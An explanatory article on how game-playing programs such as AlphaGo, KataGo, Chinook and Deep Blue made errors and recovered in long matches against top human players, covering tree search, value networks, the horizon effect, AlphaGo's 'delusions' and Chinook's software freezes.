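# How game-playing AI systems fail and recover in long matches against top human players

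## What counts as a failure or a recovery in a long match?

Game-playing AI systems are programs that choose moves in games such as chess, Go, poker and real-time strategy video games. In many of these games, the best programs are now stronger than any human. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, and in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Such programs still lose single games, sometimes through errors a strong human would have avoided, and they occasionally lose a match. Here, a game is one contest from start to result, and a match is a series of games between the same opponents.

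The most recent large test took place in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games within five days against KataGo, a free program that professionals use for training. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Shin received a handicap of two extra stones, a head start given to the weaker side. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he lost the first game and won the other two. The International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* puts his win probability in the first game above 99% before he made a critical error in the lower-right corner. KataGo therefore recovered from a position that seemed lost in that game, but still lost the match.

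### How a program chooses a move

Every position in chess or Go has a correct assessment, even if nobody knows it, which is the result of the game if both sides play perfectly from there on. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) call this the optimal value function in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo. A computer could find it by trying every sequence of moves, but there are roughly b^d sequences, where b is the number of legal moves in a position and d is the length of the game. With the paper's figures (b about 35 and d about 80 for chess, 250 and 150 for Go), that is more than 10^123 sequences in chess and more than 10^359 in Go. Practical programs therefore look ahead only part of the way, which is called tree search, and estimate the value of the positions where they stop.

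In older chess programs, people wrote the estimate by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the design that Stockfish, a leading open-source program, used at the time. Stockfish took features of a position, such as each side's pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king, multiplied each by a weight, and added up the results. A fast search called alpha-beta went through moves and replies, discarding any branch provably worse than one it already had. The weighted sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so a quiescence search played out any pending captures and checks before the sum was calculated.

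AlphaGo used neural networks instead of the hand-written sum. A neural network is a large formula with numbers that training adjusts until its outputs fit the examples. AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move a prior probability, which guides where the search looks first. Its value network takes a position and, without playing it out, produces a value estimate, which is the program's own estimate of its chance of winning. DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games. It then improved the network through self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

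The search combines the policy and value networks by running many simulations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, it takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the move's average value so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's prior probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it (AlphaGo mixed the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game) and uses the result to update the averages of the moves that led there. Each simulation counts as a visit, and the total number of visits for one decision measures how long the program searches. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

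The bonus term keeps the search away from bad moves, but it can also keep it away from a good one. Suppose two moves have the same average value, but the first has a prior of 50% and the second has a prior of 0.01%. The first move gets about 5,000 visits before its bonus shrinks to the level of the second's. If the second move wins the game, the program may run out of time before examining it properly.

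AlphaZero, DeepMind's later and more general program, uses a single network for both outputs and learned from self-play alone, starting from random moves. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish. A program that searches so selectively depends heavily on its network, and this helps it as long as the network is right.

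The value network predicts who would win if a strong program played both sides, so its estimate is not a forecast of the result against a human opponent. The Korea Times reports that at the start of the third game in Seoul, the analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning, equal to a lead of 18.5 points, simply because of his two-stone handicap. Yet he had lost the first game with the same handicap. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, he said that at first he could not win a single practice game with that handicap against a program of similar strength.

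### Blunders and lost points

The strictest definition of an error uses the true result of the position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) counts a chess move as a blunder if it worsens the result that the player could have forced, by turning a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Under this definition, a player in a lost position cannot blunder.

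If two stones are enough for a perfect player to win, as the 99% suggests, KataGo was in a losing position before its first move in each game of the Seoul match. So it could have lost the third game, in which Shin's estimate never fell below 95%, without blundering. Losing a handicap game is weak evidence of a failure, much weaker than losing an even game from a good position.

The strict definition is hard to apply because the true result is usually unknown. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only chess positions with at most six pieces, for which there are tablebases, complete tables that list the result of every position under perfect play, computed backwards from the final positions. Tables for seven pieces already took more than a hundred terabytes, so for a full board researchers use a less strict test. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study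 of human chess moves, labels a move a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more, with the chess engine Stockfish as the judge. This test works for any position, but the label is only as good as the judge, and it is hard to find a judge for a program that is itself stronger than all humans.

A program can win nearly every game and still blunder often. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) distinguish superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which picks an optimal move in every legal position, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four, where a solver can check every move, and the programs played well but repeatedly abandoned winning lines.

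A move that gives up points is not necessarily a failure, because a half-point win in Go counts as much as a fifty-point win. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that programs trained only to maximise the chance of winning choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by small margins. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point in the first game of their 2017 match. Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reports the explanation of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that the program aimed to win, not to win by a lot. A commentator who sees such a program give away three points cannot conclude that it has gone wrong, because the move may have made the win safer or left the program's chances unchanged.

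KataGo is a partial exception. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) explains that the program's search maximises the sum of two terms, one for winning or losing (+1 or −1) and a smaller one that grows with the expected score margin. The designer added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. Slack moves by KataGo in a won position are therefore slightly stronger evidence of a failure than AlphaGo's were.

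### Why the alarm comes late

Spectators usually follow a match on a graph of value estimates, and they tend to look for the error where the graph drops. An invented example shows why this can mislead them. Suppose a program's estimates on four successive turns are 70%, 70%, 68% and 25%, and that a perfect player could give the true result each time.

| The program's turn | Value estimate before the move | True result under perfect play |
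|---|---|---|
| Move 81 | 70% | Win |
| Move 83 | 70% | Loss |
| Move 85 | 68% | Loss |
| Move 87 | 25% | Loss |

The blunder is move 81, which turned a won position into a lost one without changing the system's estimate. The estimate drops six moves later, when the opponent's winning sequence is short enough for the search to reach its end. The game was already lost by move 85, so that move cannot be the blunder, although it looks like one on a graph of the estimate because it is the system's last move before the drop.

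If the opponent had made a mistake at move 84 or 86, the program would have been winning again, and its estimate of the position might never have changed. An error that the opponent doesn't punish can therefore be missing from the program's own record. The estimate can also collapse without a recent blunder, if the position had been lost for a long time and the estimate had been too high.

### Four sources of failure

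The simplest source of failure is a bug in the code. For example, a timer might cut the search short, or a rule about repeated positions might be wrong, so the program plays a move it would not have chosen if the code had worked as intended. Engineers can often fix a bug quickly once they can reproduce it, and the resulting bad move is poor evidence about the program's general judgement.

A misjudged position, where the code works as intended but the value estimate is wrong, is harder to deal with. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) gives an example in which Black has to save a group of stones. The solution involves a rare pattern, *ishinoshita*, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then plays on the vacated points to capture stones in return. The paper describes some of a Go network's evaluations there as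 "completely opposite" for the player to move, and suggests, without having tested it, that such patterns are too rare in the training data. Experienced humans also find the problem difficult. A blind spot is a whole class of positions that a program persistently misjudges.

Search can fail even when the evaluation is sound, because the program looks in the wrong place or not far enough ahead. The classic form is the horizon effect, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named in 1973. The program does not take an unavoidable loss into account because it lies beyond the depth of the search. For example, a chess program that looks six moves ahead (counting both sides' moves) might find that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook first would delay that loss to the eighth move, beyond the search depth. The search then finds only the loss of the rook, which is better than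 losing the queen, so the program gives up the rook and later loses the queen as well. Programs with a policy network can also search too narrowly, and may miss a strong move only one step away if the network gives it a low prior.

Finally, a program can reach a situation absent from its training. Self-play covers the positions the program tends to reach, and an opponent that plays differently may lead it to others. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes an AlphaZero-type Go program facing a second program trained only to beat it. The second program kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed, which ends a game of Go, and the AlphaZero-type program lost. The paper's tentative explanation is that the losing program had seen boards like these only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten what passing led to.

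The same case shows how the sources combine. The policy network gave passing a very low prior, so the search did not explore it until the end of the game. The value network then rated the pass at 1.0, a confident prediction of a win. In one instance, further search lowered the value to 0.23, closer to the truth, but the program still chose the pass because it had already received so many visits. More thinking time is the natural remedy for a horizon effect, but it may help much less when the value estimate is confident and wrong.

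### Two kinds of recovery

A recovery within a game means coming back from a losing position to draw or win, as KataGo did in Shin's first game. By the strict definition of a blunder, such a comeback always requires an error by the opponent, since a lost position stays lost against perfect play. The program can make that error more likely by choosing, among moves with the same true result, one that is much harder for the opponent to answer correctly. Anderson and colleagues discuss this as speculative play.

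Recovery within a match means playing well again after a lost game. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee, then won the fifth after 280 moves (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Such a win has several possible explanations. The system may have learned from the defeat. Engineers may have repaired it between the games, in which case the recovery is the joint work of the engineers and the program. Or nothing may have changed. A program that wins four games out of five on average will also win four out of five of the games that follow a defeat, even if it still has every weakness. In the designs that the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers describe, the networks learn during training and the search only uses them during play, so a blind spot carries over to the next game unless somebody retrains the program.

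### What a long match can reveal

A long match is a harder test than a single game partly because people learn between games. Lee drew on his experience of game four in game five, according to *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the games. He played the first 16 moves unusually fast, as if he had prepared them and expected AlphaGo's replies, but he still lost. Shin had months to learn. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that he put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70% if he could steer it into the endgame, so in the third game he avoided complex fighting and built territory. Even so, he said afterwards that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

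The other reason is the number of decisions. Five games of Go at 150 moves each require about 375 moves from the program, and real games are often longer (the three in Seoul took 245, 290 and 221 moves). If the program blundered on average once in a thousand decisions, independently each time, the chance of at least one blunder in the match would be about 31% (1 − 0.999^375). Real decisions are not independent or equally risky. Most are easy for a strong program, and a few difficult ones carry most of the risk. An opponent who has studied the program can try to create more of these difficult decisions.

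## Why did AlphaGo lose its fourth game against Lee Sedol?

AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol on 13 March 2016 from a position it was probably winning. It answered one unexpected move badly, and its value estimate stayed high for several turns as Lee took the lead. DeepMind's researchers have discussed the loss mostly in tweets, talks and interviews, and have left part of the cause unexplained.

### The game

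AlphaGo had already won the first three games, and with them the match. The two sides played without a handicap, and each had two hours plus three 60-second overtime periods. Lee played White, so AlphaGo made the odd-numbered moves.

Lee had used the earlier games to look for weaknesses in AlphaGo. In game three, while losing, he created a double ko, a fight in which captures can repeat in two places. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver* that no earlier Go program had dealt correctly with such positions. AlphaGo handled this one correctly and won the game.

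In game four, Lee returned to a strategy he had been trying since game two. According to Michael Redmond, a professional who commented on the match in English, Lee took secure territory early, let AlphaGo build up a large, loosely held area, and invaded it at the last minute (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). This made the result depend largely on one fight.

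AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between opposing stones, in the centre of the board. Hassabis said in tweets quoted by NPR (2016) that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was the mistake, and that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo's moves after the drop puzzled the commentators, and *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, a news report from the same day, calls some of those moves "baffling". AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

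### How the search divides its visits

AlphaGo's search had to find Lee's wedge, and then the right answer to it, among hundreds of legal moves. It follows the move with the highest Q + u, the average value so far plus a bonus, and Silver and colleagues give the bonus in full:

u = c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here P is the move's prior, N is its number of visits, T is the total visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that controls how widely the search explores. While a move goes unvisited, its bonus grows slowly as T rises, so the search eventually tries every move. The same rule chooses moves for both sides inside the search, so it also determines how closely the program examines each move the opponent might make.

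Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opponent has four possible moves, that c is 1, and that values run from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Suppose also that all four moves have the same value so far, including any the search hasn't tried yet. After 10,000 visits, the search will have divided them roughly like this:

| Opponent's move | Prior | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6,000 |
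| B | 30% | 3,000 |
| C | 9.99% | 999 |
| D | 0.01% | 1 |

If the moves have equal values, the search ends up visiting them in proportion to their priors, because that makes their bonuses equal. After 10,000 visits, move A has about 6,000 of them, so its bonus is 0.6 × 100 / 6,001, or about 0.01. Move D, still unvisited, has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 / 1, which is also 0.01, so the search first visits D at about this point.

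If D's first evaluation is 0.05 better than the other moves, D has the highest total and the search keeps returning to it until its average falls, so the low prior has only caused a delay. But if the evaluation is 0.02 worse, D's bonus has to make up the difference, and the search won't try D again until it has made about 198,000 visits in total. A strong move with a tiny prior can therefore stay hidden if the program's evaluation of the resulting position is also too low.

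### Was the wedge a surprise to AlphaGo?

The usual claim is that AlphaGo gave move 78 a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, which is about the prior of move D. The evidence here is second-hand. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon and other Go players discussed the move on a forum after the game, and one of them wrote that Hassabis had given the figure in an interview. The same player guessed that it came from the policy network, which is plausible because that network supplies the priors.

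The prior of move 78 could affect only AlphaGo's preparation for the move. Once Lee had played the wedge, the program was searching for a reply, so the priors of the possible replies mattered instead. Preparation still matters, because AlphaGo goes on searching during the opponent's turn and keeps the part of its search below the move actually played, as Silver and colleagues explain. In the invented example, the program has 6,000 visits of useful analysis if the opponent plays A, but only one if the opponent plays D.

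The forum player suggested that AlphaGo's reading was weak at move 79 for this reason. A human who meets an unexpected move usually stops to think, but another participant posted a chart showing that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so. The published design extends the search when the most-visited move differs from the move with the highest value, but it has no rule for a surprising move by the opponent.

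Lack of preparation can explain a hasty move 79, but not the next few turns. At moves 81, 83 and 85, AlphaGo was searching the fight on the board and could reuse its analysis from earlier turns. If lack of preparation had been the only problem, its value estimate should have started to fall well before move 87.

### Did move 78 actually work?

On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Garlock reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced the move didn't work against correct play. Garlock also reports that senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand why AlphaGo had gone wrong.

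Solomon, a strong amateur, reached a similar view. He argued that Lee would have been worse off if AlphaGo had played at L10 instead of K10, the point next to it. If that is right, AlphaGo was still winning after the wedge, and move 79 was the blunder. Another participant pointed out that if the wedge had worked against every reply, AlphaGo's losing mistake would have to lie earlier in the game. This rests on human analysis because the position is far too large to solve exhaustively.

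An unsound move can still be the best one available in a lost position, if it is hard to answer. Solomon thought the wedge was Lee's best move and the most complicated. A strong human could easily have made AlphaGo's mistake at move 79, because the correct reply, L10, wasn't obvious. One professional who was watching said afterwards that he had not seen it, and according to Solomon neither Gu Li nor Ke Jie, two of the world's top players, covered it when discussing the move on their live streams.

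### A search that stopped short, or a wrong evaluation?

Aja Huang, who shared first authorship of the AlphaGo paper, discussed the error in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. According to a forum member's notes on the recording, posted in the thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang listed two explanations on a slide, both with question marks. One was a horizon effect, with the answer "too deep in the tree". The other was a weakness of the value network, caused by too few similar positions in the training data.

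The two explanations must both be right, meaning that AlphaGo's search stopped before the fight ended and that AlphaGo misjudged the positions where it stopped. If it had judged those positions correctly, stopping there wouldn't have mattered, and if the search had reached the end of the fight, a poor evaluation along the way would have done much less harm.

The timing fits a horizon effect fairly well, because at move 87 the search started eight moves closer to the end of the fight than it had at move 79. But Hassabis's figures are the value network's own output, so the network rated AlphaGo's chances as good when AlphaGo was losing.

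The quick playouts that supplied half of each evaluation in the published version might have exposed the error. But they used a much simpler policy, which matched expert human moves 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network, according to the paper. When a fight depends on one exact sequence, such playouts will often get the moves wrong for both sides. Silver and colleagues note that evaluation by playouts is frequently inaccurate.

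Huang's point about the training data also fits the way DeepMind built the value network. The policy network that played its self-play training games began as a predictor of human moves, so positions that arise only after very unlikely moves would be rare in those games. The wedge may therefore have caused two problems, because the search gives few visits to a move with a tiny prior and the value network had little training on the positions that follow. This is an inference from the published design of the October 2015 version, which the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label v13. The slides label the version that played in Seoul v18.

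Huang also said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The note-taker gathered that DeepMind had mostly just trained the program further. If so, this suggests that the value network was the main weakness, although better networks also make a search more effective. An audience member asked how many similar weaknesses remained in AlphaGo, but the notes don't record Huang's answer.

### Why did the later moves look so weak?

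Once AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances had collapsed, it needed Lee to make a mistake. Silver recalls it "started to behave rather oddly at that point". A horizon effect is a natural explanation for these moves too, since a threat the opponent has to answer delays the loss by two moves.

AlphaGo's averaging could produce much the same behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a calm move has a value of 12%, while a threat has a value of 8% if the opponent finds the one correct answer and 95% otherwise. If nine out of ten of the search's visits go to the correct answer, the threat's average is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 95%, or 16.7%. The program then prefers the threat, although a professional will answer it correctly and leave the program worse off than before. With more visits, the search would concentrate on the correct answer and the average would fall, but the program may overvalue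 other threats in the same way.

This account fits the design, but there is little evidence for it. In the notes on his talk, Huang uses the term "horizon effect" for the missed answer to move 78 and doesn't discuss the later moves. The value network may also have kept misjudging the position. AlphaGo's published rule was to resign when its estimate fell below 10%. If the Seoul version followed the same rule, its estimate was at least 10% for most of the 93 moves between the drop and its resignation, although Silver remembers the position as hopeless by then.

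Either way, AlphaGo did not recover within the game. Threats with one clear answer are a poor way to come back against a professional because they give him little chance to make a mistake.

### Silver's account of "delusions"

DeepMind's researchers called this kind of misjudgment a delusion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Silver says the team had established before the match that AlphaGo developed one "in around one in five games". He describes a delusion as a hole in the program's knowledge that lasted for tens of moves. He says AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human level unless it had a delusion, in which case "the opposite was true".

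Just before the match, the team members each held up fingers to show how many games they expected AlphaGo to win. Their predictions varied widely. Silver predicted 4–1, which he says he based purely on the one-in-five figure.

Suppose that AlphaGo lost every game with a delusion and won every game without one, and that each game independently had a 20% chance of a delusion. AlphaGo would then have a 33% chance of winning 5–0, a 41% chance of winning 4–1, and about a 6% chance of losing three or more games, and so the match. Although 4–1 would be the most likely score, the result is only weak evidence for the 20% rate, because the chance of a 4–1 win would still be 33% at a 10% rate and 36% at a 30% rate.

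Silver recalled the one-in-five figure years after the match. He doesn't say how many games the team had examined, who AlphaGo's opponents were, or how the team decided that a game contained a delusion. A rate measured in games against other programs might not hold against Lee, who was looking for weaknesses.

If delusions last for tens of moves, a program's errors will come in clusters. The program may play several games without a serious mistake and then make a series of bad decisions in a single fight.

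### The win in game five

AlphaGo won the fifth game two days later, but probably not because of a repair. The team was still trying to understand the error on the rest day between the games, and the fix Huang described was in a later version. AlphaGo probably still had the same weakness, and the fifth game took a different course.

For a while it looked as though the failure had returned. Redmond said that AlphaGo made an apparent mistake at move 48, similar to the one in game four. Then, after moves 58 and 59, a group of AlphaGo's stones on the left died. DeepMind published a commentary on the game by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in 2015, and it includes the program's value estimates:

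| Move | Situation (AlphaGo is White) | AlphaGo's value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | White protects a corner in the opening | 56% |
| 59 | White's group on the left dies | Barely changed |
| 68 | White has gained territory and a strong wall at the bottom | Above 70% |
| 80 | Lee has just chosen safety over a move into the centre | 76% |
| 90 | Lee's attempt to reduce White's area has failed | 84% |
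| 144 | Shortly before the endgame | 92% |

Fan checked the program's data and concluded that AlphaGo was not confused as it had been in game four. He wrote that the exchange at moves 58 and 59 was a poor choice by human standards, but that AlphaGo, playing White, was not behind on the whole board. The dead stones were also still useful because they spoiled a reply that Black would otherwise have had at the bottom, which made AlphaGo's move 60 there very valuable. Fan thought that Lee's unexpected gain on the left may have made him too comfortable, and that this contributed to his retreat at move 79, perhaps the move Lee regretted most in the match.

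AlphaGo recovered in the match by winning game five, but it probably did not come from behind within that game. If the value estimates were right, it was never behind. Redmond found it hard to say who was ahead at any point.

AlphaGo's team misjudged game five. Silver says they were convinced that AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion and only realised their mistake in the last few moves. In both games, the program estimated its chance of winning at around 70% when strong observers had reason to doubt it. The team could not have told from the number alone that the estimate was wrong in game four and apparently right in game five.

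### What DeepMind changed before the match with Ke Jie

DeepMind spent much of the following year working on the weakness that Lee had found. In The Verge's *AlphaGo's victory isn't a defeat for humans*, published in May 2017, Hassabis said that "it's not like a traditional program where you just fix a bug". Instead, the team had to get AlphaGo to play more of the positions it misjudged and learn from them.

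He said the team could do this by using adversarial opponents, which push the program into unfamiliar positions, and by keeping several versions of AlphaGo to play against each other, which would make the training games more varied. Both methods address a basic limit of self-play, which is that two copies of a program with the same blind spot may never play the moves that would expose it.

The team also wrote a separate algorithm to search AlphaGo's self-play games for positions where it seemed to have this kind of problem. They collected these positions in a library and tested each new system on them. A system's overall win rate can rise even if the weakness remains, so these tests let the team measure progress on the weakness itself.

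The earlier AlphaGo generated millions of self-play games but did not use its search to improve its networks. AlphaGo Master, the version that played Ke Jie, trained both networks on the results of its own searches. In the earlier example, if a long search found that move D was good, training could raise D's prior, and the next search would look at it much sooner. This only works if the search examines the move closely enough to find its value, so opponents that force neglected moves onto the board are still useful.

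AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, which The Verge took as a sign that DeepMind had closed the gaps. Three games are weak evidence, though, because a program that still lost one game in five would win three in a row about half the time. A more informative result comes from Silver, who says in the podcast that the next version of AlphaGo after the Lee match won 60 games out of 60 against strong human players. At the old rate of one loss in five, the chance of that would be about 1 in 650,000. The program may still have had rarer weaknesses, or some that none of these opponents knew how to expose. Outsiders had little chance to look for them, because Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from competition after the Ke match.

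### Does pure self-play remove the holes?

Silver attributes AlphaGo's errors partly to the human data and partly to the search and the learning algorithm. He thinks the way to remove them is to let the program correct itself through more self-play. When it loses from a position it expected to win, training adjusts its evaluation of that position. Later versions learned this way, without any human games. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and beat the earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

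*Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a test that provides the most direct evidence. The team had collected 100 positions that AlphaGo misjudged because of what they called delusions, and the fully trained AlphaZero judged all of them correctly. When the researchers restarted the training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. This is good evidence that self-play can repair known errors without special training on them. It is much weaker evidence about errors that nobody has found yet, because the test contains only positions that caused trouble for an earlier program.

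Silver accepts in the podcast that correcting one error can create another, but argues that the process still leads towards perfect play if the program has enough capacity, for example to store every position in a large table. He puts the number of Go positions at about 10^170, so a real network has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them, and his argument no longer guarantees progress towards perfect play. Winning 100–0 against an older version does not prove that the errors are gone, since the older version may not know how to reach the new one's weak positions. KataGo, which also learned by self-play, later turned out to have a serious blind spot, and Mondaq's *Man Beats AI At Board Game, Go Figure* describes how a human beat a Go program by using weaknesses that another program had found.

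## How did the first champion-level chess and draughts programs fail?

The first programs to challenge world champions, in the 1990s, were quicker to change than AlphaGo because people had written their evaluation rules by hand. DeepMind spent much of a year working on the positions that AlphaGo misjudged, whereas an engineer could add a rule to one of the earlier programs in the evening and the champion would face a different program the next morning. The two best-documented are Chinook, a draughts program that played Marion Tinsley in 1992 and 1994, and IBM's Deep Blue, which played the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 1997.

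### Chinook against Tinsley, 1992

Draughts, or checkers, uses the dark squares of a chessboard. Each side has twelve pieces, which move diagonally and capture by jumping. A piece that reaches the far edge becomes a king and can also move backwards.

*Man Versus Machine* is a game-by-game account of the 1992 match by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the University of Alberta team that built Chinook. The program began each game from a library of known openings and then searched, often 19 to 23 moves ahead (counting both sides' moves). It also had databases with the exact results of billions of endgame positions. It scored positions in points, with one piece worth 100. Schaeffer usually started to worry when Chinook was 20 points down, and at 75 down he thought the game was probably over.

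Tinsley had lost only five games since 1950. The governing bodies of draughts refused to let a computer play for the human title, so he resigned it and signed a contract to play Chinook. The governing bodies then hastily created a separate man-machine championship, as Schaeffer recalls in an essay on Tinsley. Schaeffer predicted that Chinook would lose 4–0 or 5–1 and privately feared worse. Tinsley won four games to two, with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*.

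| Game | Winner | Schaeffer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley | Chinook followed a weak published opening, then chose a losing move that its search had scored as a draw |
| 8 | Chinook | Tinsley chose a simplifying move in a complicated position and missed a better one |
| 14 | Chinook | Tinsley made a mistake, and Chinook's search later reached a won endgame in its database |
| 18 | Tinsley | Chinook stopped responding in a drawn position, and the team resigned |
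| 25 | Tinsley | An unfamiliar order of moves took Chinook out of its opening library |
| 39 | Tinsley | Chinook, which needed a win, chose a new move over one that led to a draw |

In game five, Chinook played an opening that the team had copied from a manual without realising that experts considered it weak. It fought back to a nearly level score, and its search then found two moves that seemed to draw. The team had programmed it to choose the drawing move that gave the opponent more chances to go wrong, so it played 10-15 (from square 10 to square 15). A few more minutes of search would have shown that this move lost and that the alternative, 26-31, drew. Chinook had acted on its search's first report of a draw. By Schaeffer's rule of thumb, first reports were correct about 65% of the time, second reports 95% and third reports 99%.

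Deeper search did not help Chinook in game 25. Its knowledge of the opening applied only if Tinsley played 27-23 before 28-24, but he played 28-24 first. At a search depth of 19, Chinook's replies appeared safe, leaving it only 10 points behind. Several moves later, it was about to play 09-14, supposedly the correct move, when a search to depth 23 showed that line leaving it more than half a piece behind. It switched to 06-10, whose score then fell to −56. Chinook spent 11 minutes without finding anything better, and according to Tinsley the game was lost once it had played 06-10. If 09-14 was a draw, it was a very narrow one, and Chinook's search was too shallow to find it.

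Chinook then gave up a piece for a little counterplay, because its search assumed that Tinsley had found everything it had found. Schaeffer called this assumption a serious weakness in the program. He thought that another move, 18-23, would at least have forced Tinsley to show that he knew the long winning variation. The assumption also made Chinook less likely to provoke the mistake that any comeback requires.

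Tinsley missed a win against Chinook in game seven. Chinook had reached a lost position because it underestimated the danger to "loose men", pieces that a king can attack from behind. Schaeffer's team had noticed this weakness after game five. Tinsley considered the winning move, 27-23, but believed it only drew, and he admitted the next morning that he had been wrong. The game ended in a draw, and Chinook still had the weakness.

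Chinook was lucky in game one as well. It announced a draw after its search reached an endgame in its databases, and Tinsley could not make progress. The team later found errors in some of the databases, including values that the draw result had depended on.

### The loss without a bad move

After 17 games, Chinook led by two wins to one. In game 18, it had 33 minutes left for its last four moves before the time control, the deadline for completing a set number of moves. As Schaeffer waited on the stage, a message appeared saying that the program would move in 95 seconds, but no move came. With two minutes left, the team forced it to move, stopped the clock and asked for a meeting.

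The team first suspected the heat, because hotel staff had left the air conditioning off overnight and the room was well over 80 degrees Fahrenheit that morning. Tinsley and the organisers agreed to let Chinook continue on a backup machine, but the team decided that resigning would be more sporting, although published analysis gave the position as a draw. The forfeit levelled the match at two wins each.

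The same fault appeared in game 20, which Tinsley offered to call a draw, and again two days later in game 22. In between, the team spent a weekend trying to reproduce it and failed, but found a different error that had made Chinook up to three times slower in some positions. After game 22, the team examined the frozen program and found a possible cause. Chinook ran on eight processors, and perhaps only one could print at a time. If an alarm made a processor print its move while it was already printing something else, the new message might wait forever for the interrupted one to finish.

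The team added code to prevent this, and the fault did not return in the 17 games that followed. This is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because by Schaeffer's count the same software had played 101 games on the same machine without freezing before game 18. Schaeffer never found out why the fault appeared three times in five games.

Schaeffer considered the forfeit the turning point of the match. If game 18 had been a draw, Tinsley would have had to take risks to catch up. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) reports that Tinsley went to church that Sunday and that Schaeffer thought he came back "revitalized". Tinsley won game 25 and then drew 13 games in a row, so Chinook had to try to win game 39. If every other result had been the same, a draw in game 18 would have left the match level before that final game, but both sides would probably have played differently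 with a different score.

### The rematch of 1994

Chinook's team blamed mistakes in its opening library for three of the four losses in London and the freeze for the fourth. For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, they gave the program a library about twelve times as large, taken mainly from another draughts program. They spent months checking it by deep search and corrected several hundred positions. Chinook also had a faster computer and the complete database of endgames with four pieces on each side.

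Tinsley and Chinook drew all six games they played. In game two, Tinsley made an early mistake but found the only path to a draw. After the sixth game, he withdrew because of his health, and Chinook received the title under the rules. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995. Six draws are too few to show which player was stronger, and Schaeffer's team left the question open.

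Chinook lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992. In 1994 and 1995, it lost one of 196 and was in serious trouble in one other, and the team traced both to programming errors. By then, the main remaining danger was mistakes in the code rather than opponents outplaying the program.

### Deep Blue's defeat in 1996

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov then studied its play, identified weaknesses, and won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two.

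The match was level when Kasparov offered a draw in game five. The Deep Blue team declined, and the program lost that game and the last one. Because people decided to play on, the refusal is poor evidence of how well the program played, though the loss that followed did result from the program's play.

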